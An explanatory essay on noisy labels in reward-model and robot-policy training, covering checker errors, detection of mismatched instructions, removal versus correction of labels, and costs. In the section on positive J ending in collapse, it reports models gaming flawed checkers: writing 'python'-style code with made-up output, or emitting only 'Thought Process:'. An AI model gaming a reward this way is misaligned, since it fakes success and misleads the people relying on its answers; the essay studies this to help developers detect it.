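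One reason may be that questions aren't independent. The derivation of J treats each question separately, but the same network answers all of them, and what it learns from correctly labelled questions can carry over to mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues saw this when half the references were wrong. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose at about the same rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind. This carry-over may also explain why making 10% of references wrong lowered the score of Zhu and Kang's model by only 1.5 points.

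### A positive J can still end in collapse

A checker's errors can also depend on how an answer looks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One checker rewarded every right answer and any answer that contained the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of sums solved on the first try fell to 0.6% with this checker, compared with 85.6% with a perfect one.

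J could not fall below 0 in this experiment because the checker rewarded every right answer, which kept *a* at 1. The theory assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of a false reward, but here that chance depended on a word the model could choose to write.

Suppose a model's ordinary answers are right 60% of the time and earn an average reward of 0.6. It writes Python-style answers 2% of the time, and these are always wrong but always earn 1. Only about 5% of its wrong answers get a reward, so J is 0.95. But because Python-style answers earn more, training makes them more common until the model writes little else, and by then both J and accuracy are close to 0. In Egashira and colleagues' example, the trained model wrote some code and made up its output, giving about −33 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

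If the checker rewarded the word only half the time, a Python-style answer would earn 0.5, less than an ordinary answer, and the model would stop using that style. Egashira and colleagues found that models did not exploit such a false reward. Rewarding a different keyword, "Certainly", did less damage because the model could put it in front of correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

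The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that gave overly high scores to phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

### A description that names the wrong action

Random errors in descriptions partly cancel out while a reward model trains. But the trained network always gives the same score to the same description and behaviour, so any remaining mistake will recur in every similar attempt.

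Reward models usually give scores instead of a yes or no, but a similar test applies. In a group-based update, the average score for right behaviour has to be higher than that for the wrong behaviour the agent tries. LEARN's agents used PPO with rewards at every step, so the formula for learning speed doesn't apply exactly to them.

Suppose the task is to climb down a ladder, but its description says "go left". A good reward model might reward going left in 70% of attempts and climbing down in 10%, which gives J = −0.6 for this task. If 14 other tasks each have a J of 0.5, the average over all 15 is still 0.43, but that doesn't help the agent on the ladder. A correct description of one task could help an agent with another in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but not in the LEARN experiment, where each task had its own agents.

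The game's own reward for reaching the goal can make up for a misleading score. That may be why the Task 6 description that left out the ladder didn't significantly slow learning, even though it led LEARN to discourage "down".

A wrong word that many workers use is a problem only if the person giving the instructions uses it differently. If everyone calls the rope a "stick", an instruction to climb the stick works. But if workers habitually write "left" for leaps to the right, the model will reward a leap to the right whenever a user asks for one to the left.

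Leaving something out is usually less harmful than saying the opposite. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. In that study, reversing the criteria reduced the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete lists lowered it more gradually.

To find a description that names the wrong action, a developer would have to check J for each instruction separately, for example by scoring ten clips that follow it and ten that don't. The ten that don't follow it should include clips of whatever the agent has recently been doing to earn rewards, because a mistake like the one with "python" is rare at first and becomes common only during training.

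## Is it better to leave bad descriptions in, remove them or correct them?

Few experiments compare leaving in, removing and correcting descriptions that name the wrong action. In those that do, correction did best when most of the corrections were right. Removal is safer when many corrections would be wrong. Leaving the errors in can be cheapest if they are random and new labels cost little.

### Right behaviour, wrong instruction

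*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings in which the robot does something sensible but the attached instruction is wrong. For example, the robot picks up a bottle, but the label says "Place bottle in box". A filter for failed or clumsy attempts would keep this recording because nothing is wrong with the movement. LEARN's screening would also keep it, because the text is neither empty praise nor a repeat.

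Holk and colleagues trained policies by imitation, where the network learns to copy the recorded actions, and used no reward model. But a reward model also has to learn from recordings and text which words go with which behaviour, so a way of finding descriptions that don't match their recordings is useful for both kinds of training.

Their method compares each recording, or episode, with similar ones:

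1. One network turns each camera's video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the robot's joint positions and actions. Similar movements get similar lists. The instructions play no part in this step.
2. For each episode, the program finds the 30 most similar ones and counts their instructions, giving closer episodes more weight.
3. It also averages the lists of all the episodes that share an instruction, and checks which average the episode is closest to.
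4. It combines steps 2 and 3 into a probability for each possible instruction. If the most probable instruction differs from the label, it flags the episode and proposes the other instruction.

If 30% of labels are wrong at random and an episode's 30 neighbours all show the same task, about 21 of them should still have the right label. So this works for the same reason that random errors partly cancel out in training.

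The program does all this separately for each camera and for the joint data, because a camera's view may be blocked. It gives each source a reliability

r = 1 − H/log C

where C is the number of possible instructions and H is the entropy of the source's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A source that finds all the instructions equally likely has r = 0, and one that is certain has r = 1. The program raises each source's probabilities to the power r and multiplies them together, so a blocked camera has little influence.

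On one set of real recordings with 30% of the instructions replaced at random, the method found 99.2% of the wrong instructions, and 97.9% of its proposed corrections were right. It also did well in simulation when the errors fell mainly on similar episodes. But it will probably fail once most of an episode's neighbours share the same wrong label, because the error then matches their labels.

The method assumes a fixed list of instructions with several episodes for each, so a developer would have to group crowdsourced descriptions with the same meaning before looking for mismatches.

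### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Holk and colleagues then trained policies on simulated LIBERO tasks where 30% of the instructions were wrong, both with and without removing the flagged episodes. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Test | Errors left in | Flagged episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% | 77.5% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% | 51.2% |
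| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% | 83.2% |
| LIBERO-Object, instruction changed | 15.0% | 30.9% |

Removing bad descriptions clearly helped on LIBERO-Goal, where the policy has to rely on the instruction. The 95% confidence intervals were 50.6–66.7% with the bad descriptions left in and 71.8–83.2% with them removed. On LIBERO-Spatial the intervals overlap so much that the gain may be due to chance. Removal did not help on LIBERO-10 or LIBERO-Object, probably because the policy could often work out the task from the scene.

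The last row shows a weakness that the ordinary LIBERO-Object score did not reveal. In this test, the policy sees a scene that was paired with "pick up the alphabet soup" in training, but it is told to pick up the milk. The policy trained on uncleaned data had tied for the best score on the ordinary test but succeeded in only 15.0% of attempts here. It grasped the object suggested by the scene in 40.3% of attempts and the one named in the instruction in 28.3%. When bad descriptions were removed from the training data, these grasp rates were 14.3% and 41.4%.

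Even when trained on cleaned data, the policy failed more than two-thirds of the time, so bad labels weren't its only problem. But a developer who had looked only at the ordinary score would have concluded that wrong instructions in nearly a third of the data did no harm. A developer could make the same mistake with a reward model that learns to recognise a scene and ignores the description.

Removal can also make results worse. When Holk and colleagues removed the episodes flagged by LEMoN, an earlier detection method, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 51.0% to 17.0%. LEMoN flagged errors more accurately there than on LIBERO-Spatial, where removal made little difference, so its overall accuracy doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps LEMoN removed most of the good episodes for a few tasks, but that is a guess.

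### Removal against correction on real robots

Holk and colleagues compared removing wrong instructions with correcting them on a real robot that had to focus on, move to, pick up and put down a mug or a piece of paper. They had 1,260 demonstrations and again made 30% of the instructions wrong. Each single-stage figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Stage | Errors left in | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
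| Focus | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Move to object | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up | 65% | 75% | 95% |
| Put down | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| Average | 73.8% | 78.8% | 90.0% |
| 95% interval for the average | 63.2–82.1% | 68.6–86.3% | 81.5–94.8% |

The intervals are wide because each average comes from only 80 attempts. Removal had four more successes than doing nothing (63 against 59), which could easily be chance. Correction had 72, so its advantage over doing nothing is probably real, but its advantage over removal is borderline. The intervals also don't account for randomness in training, and a second policy trained on the same data might score differently.

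With a second detection method, Confident Learning, correction again did better than removal. Success was 67.5% when the flagged descriptions were removed, 73.8% when they were left in, and 85.0% when they were corrected.

Removing episodes can discard useful data because an episode with the wrong instruction is still a good demonstration of something. Removing 30% of the 1,260 episodes would lose 378 examples of how to move the arm. Putting an object down depends heavily on precise control, and Holk and colleagues suggest that this is why removal seemed to hurt performance on that task. However, successes fell only from 10 to 8.

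This argument is weaker for a reward model, which only has to judge movements, not produce them. In LEARN's data, each clip also had up to three descriptions, so removing a bad one would usually leave two others. Removal would do more harm if the bad descriptions were concentrated on a rare behaviour. The LOReL robot did far better after its developers dropped the episodes labelled as doing nothing, though they didn't try correcting those labels.

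### When the correction may be wrong

Correcting a preference label means flipping the choice. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), which compared methods for cleaning preference data, found that removing unreliable labels worked better than flipping them. It also found that smaller, cleaner datasets can beat larger, noisier ones.

The two results needn't conflict, because the best option depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose a program flags 200 of 1,000 preference labels, and the other 800 are all correct. By the data-cost formula, labels with a random error rate p are worth (1 − 2p)² as much as clean ones. The table shows how many clean labels the dataset is worth if the flagged labels are left in, removed or corrected.

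| Flagged labels that are wrong | Leave in | Remove | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 410 | 800 | 922 |
| 70% | 518 | 800 | 774 |
| 50% | 640 | 800 | 640 |
| 10% | 922 | 800 | 410 |

Flipping the flagged labels is best if more than about 74% of them are wrong, and leaving them alone is best if fewer than about 26% are. Between those figures, removing them is best. The calculation assumes that any remaining errors are random, but a flagging program's mistakes may well not be random.

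The robot results roughly fit this, although robots have more than two possible instructions. In the experiment above, 94.9% of the main method's corrections to real errors were right, as were 85.6% of Confident Learning's, and both sets of corrections helped. On the other set of recordings, only 67.2% of Confident Learning's corrections were right, and success went from 62.5% to 60.0%. The main method's corrections raised success from 62.5% to 77.5%, but with 40 attempts per policy that gain could be chance.

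*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares the options for a reward model. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and pick the better video of a pair, then do the same for answers to questions about the videos. The scores contradicted the choices in 20.15% of cases. Because the choices agreed better with human judgement, the researchers kept them and changed the scores as little as possible to match. For example, if the choices ranked three videos from worst to best and their scores were 3, 2 and 5, the first two would both get their average of 2.5, rounded up to 3.

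A reward model trained on the original labels scored 77.1 out of 100 on a test labelled by people. Removing the contradictory scores gave 76.6, and adding them back in corrected form gave 78.0. Correction also did best on the real robot, but the gaps here are tiny, and the model with corrected scores had an extra round of training. In another run, the researchers repaired only the choices, where fewer than 1% of groups contained a contradiction, and the result dropped to 75.5. Since the score fell 1.6 points after such a small repair, a gain of 0.9 isn't convincing evidence for correction.

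### Having an AI model rewrite the labels

Fang and colleagues used AI to correct labels at scale for their robot policy, MolmoAct2. They started with 1,660 robot datasets that users had shared online and dropped 438 that an automatic quality check rated poorly. Many of the remaining recordings had labels such as "lerobot_test". They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, the original label and 12 frames from each working camera, and asked it to write an instruction of a random length between 5 and 25 words.

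They relabelled their other robot data in the same way, and the number of different instructions across all of it rose from 71,121 to 146,485. The labels became more varied but not necessarily more accurate, because asking the model for random lengths would produce different wordings even if it misunderstood the video.

Fang and colleagues tested many of MolmoAct2's design choices one at a time, but they didn't isolate the effect of relabelling on performance. They also left the new labels out of the final training for two of their main benchmarks. A real instruction seems very likely to be better than "lerobot_test", but their results don't show how much better.

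If the prompt includes the original label, a plausible but wrong one, such as "close the drawer" for a video of a drawer opening, could lead the model to repeat the mistake. A label like "lerobot_test" doesn't pose this risk because it doesn't describe a task, so the model has to rely on the frames.

But a correct original label helps a lot. In *InstructVLA* (2025), GPT-4o annotated 100 robot recordings from three images each, and did much worse when it wasn't given the human instruction. Without the instruction, it reversed the order of the actions in one case, and about a third of the common errors came from ignoring what the images showed. Newer models should do better, but three still images can fail to show whether a drawer is opening or closing.

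AI labels can still be useful when many are wrong. In *CAST* (2025), a vision-language model described what navigation robots had done and wrote instructions for alternative movements. About 60% of the descriptions and 70% of the instructions were accurate. Most of the errors concerned how the robot's movement related to its surroundings. One label was an instruction to follow a path towards a building, although the robot had left the path. Training on these labels still improved the policy. *CAST* marked each label only as right or wrong, so many of the "wrong" ones may have been partly right.

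These errors are a concern because they all come from one model, which may confuse opening with closing throughout the dataset. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to add detailed descriptions to robot recordings, and lists among its limitations that all the labels share that model's biases.

Their experiments also show that more detail isn't always better. A simulated robot closed a toaster oven 60% of the time with the plain label, 74% with descriptions of the movement, and 40% with explanations of why the robot was acting. On some tasks, all four kinds of added description did worse than the plain label.

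A second AI check can remove some errors but adds others. In *RoboGaze* (2026), human reviewers examined AI-written reports on 180 robot clips. A checking step more than halved the unsupported claims in the reports, but it also rejected more events that had really happened. A developer would therefore want a person to compare a sample of the new labels with the clips, even if another model has already checked them.

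### When correction is worth the money

Suppose a developer has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a description fits a clip, and a random 20% are wrong. To make the set as useful as 10,000 clean labels, the developer could either have someone watch every clip and correct the wrong labels, or buy about 17,800 more labels of the same quality, for a total of about 27,800.

At 10 cents per label, the extra labels cost $1,780. Correction is cheaper if it costs less than 17.8 cents per label checked, about 1.8 times the price of a new label. That cost includes the time spent confirming the 8,000 labels that were already right.

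The break-even price for checking a label rises from about 0.2 times the price of a new label when 5% of labels are wrong to 0.6 times at 10% and 5.3 times at 30%. If checking a label costs the same as buying one, which is plausible since someone has to watch the clip either way, correcting labels is better value than buying new ones once about 15% are wrong.

If a detector could pick out exactly the 2,000 wrong labels, the developer could pay up to 8.9 times the price of a new label for each correction.

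The calculation also assumes that more clips are available without extra recording. That was nearly true of LEARN, which used a public collection of recorded play, but robot demonstrations take a lot of time to record. Kim and colleagues mention a collection of 50,000 clips of people doing everyday tasks that took about 1,500 hours to record, or nearly two minutes per clip. When each extra label needs a new recording, it is usually better to correct existing labels.

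AI relabelling is so cheap that the price hardly matters. Kim and colleagues put the cost at about $0.0011 per clip, or $1,100 for a million clips. A person paid $15 an hour who spends 30 seconds on each clip costs 12.5 cents per clip, over 100 times as much. But if the AI model gets 30% of labels wrong, using it to replace labels with a 20% error rate makes the data worse.

Buying more labels from the same workers doesn't fix systematic errors. The workers who thought that a leap to the left didn't count as "go left" misjudged 60% of leaps, and another 17,800 labels from them would contain the same mistake. If leaps make up a tenth of the 10,000 clips, someone who knows the rule could correct those 1,000 labels. Even at 50 cents each, this would cost $500, less than a third of the price of the extra labels.

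### What to check first

The cheapest useful step is to relabel a small random sample. Someone who knows the task watches perhaps 200 clips, writes down what happens without looking at the existing descriptions, and then compares the two. If 40 descriptions are wrong, the noise rate is probably between 15% and 26%. Across that range, the break-even price for correction would vary from about 1 to 3.4 times the price of a new label. A developer whose correction price falls between those two figures should check more clips before deciding.

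Misspellings that leave the meaning clear shouldn't count as errors here.

The next step is to sort the errors by behaviour, important words and worker to see whether they cluster. Suppose 20 of the 200 clips show leaps, and 12 of those have wrong descriptions, compared with 28 of the other 180. The error rate is then 60% for leaps and 16% for everything else. Twenty clips are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to justify checking another 50 leaps. If most of the errors come from a few workers, the developer can review everything those workers wrote.

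Before paying for a large clean-up, the developer should also test the trained model on clips whose correct score depends on the description. For a game, the developer could take clips that start on the same ladder, some going up and some going down, and score each with both "climb up the ladder" and "climb down the ladder". A model that has learned the words will give the matching description the higher score for each kind of clip. If the same description scores higher for both, a good result on ordinary test clips is little evidence that the model has learned the difference. The descriptions in this test have to be correct, so the relabelled sample is a good source for them.

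The choice then depends on the results of the checks. If the errors are random, the developer can leave them in and buy more labelled clips when that costs less than correcting the old ones. Placeholders such as "lerobot_test" are worth replacing if the recordings were expensive. Otherwise, the developer can remove them. It is also better to remove suspicious labels that are hard to correct reliably, as long as enough examples of each behaviour remain. If one kind of behaviour is usually mislabelled, someone who knows the right answer should correct those labels. The developer should also find out why the workers got them wrong and fix the task instructions before ordering another batch.
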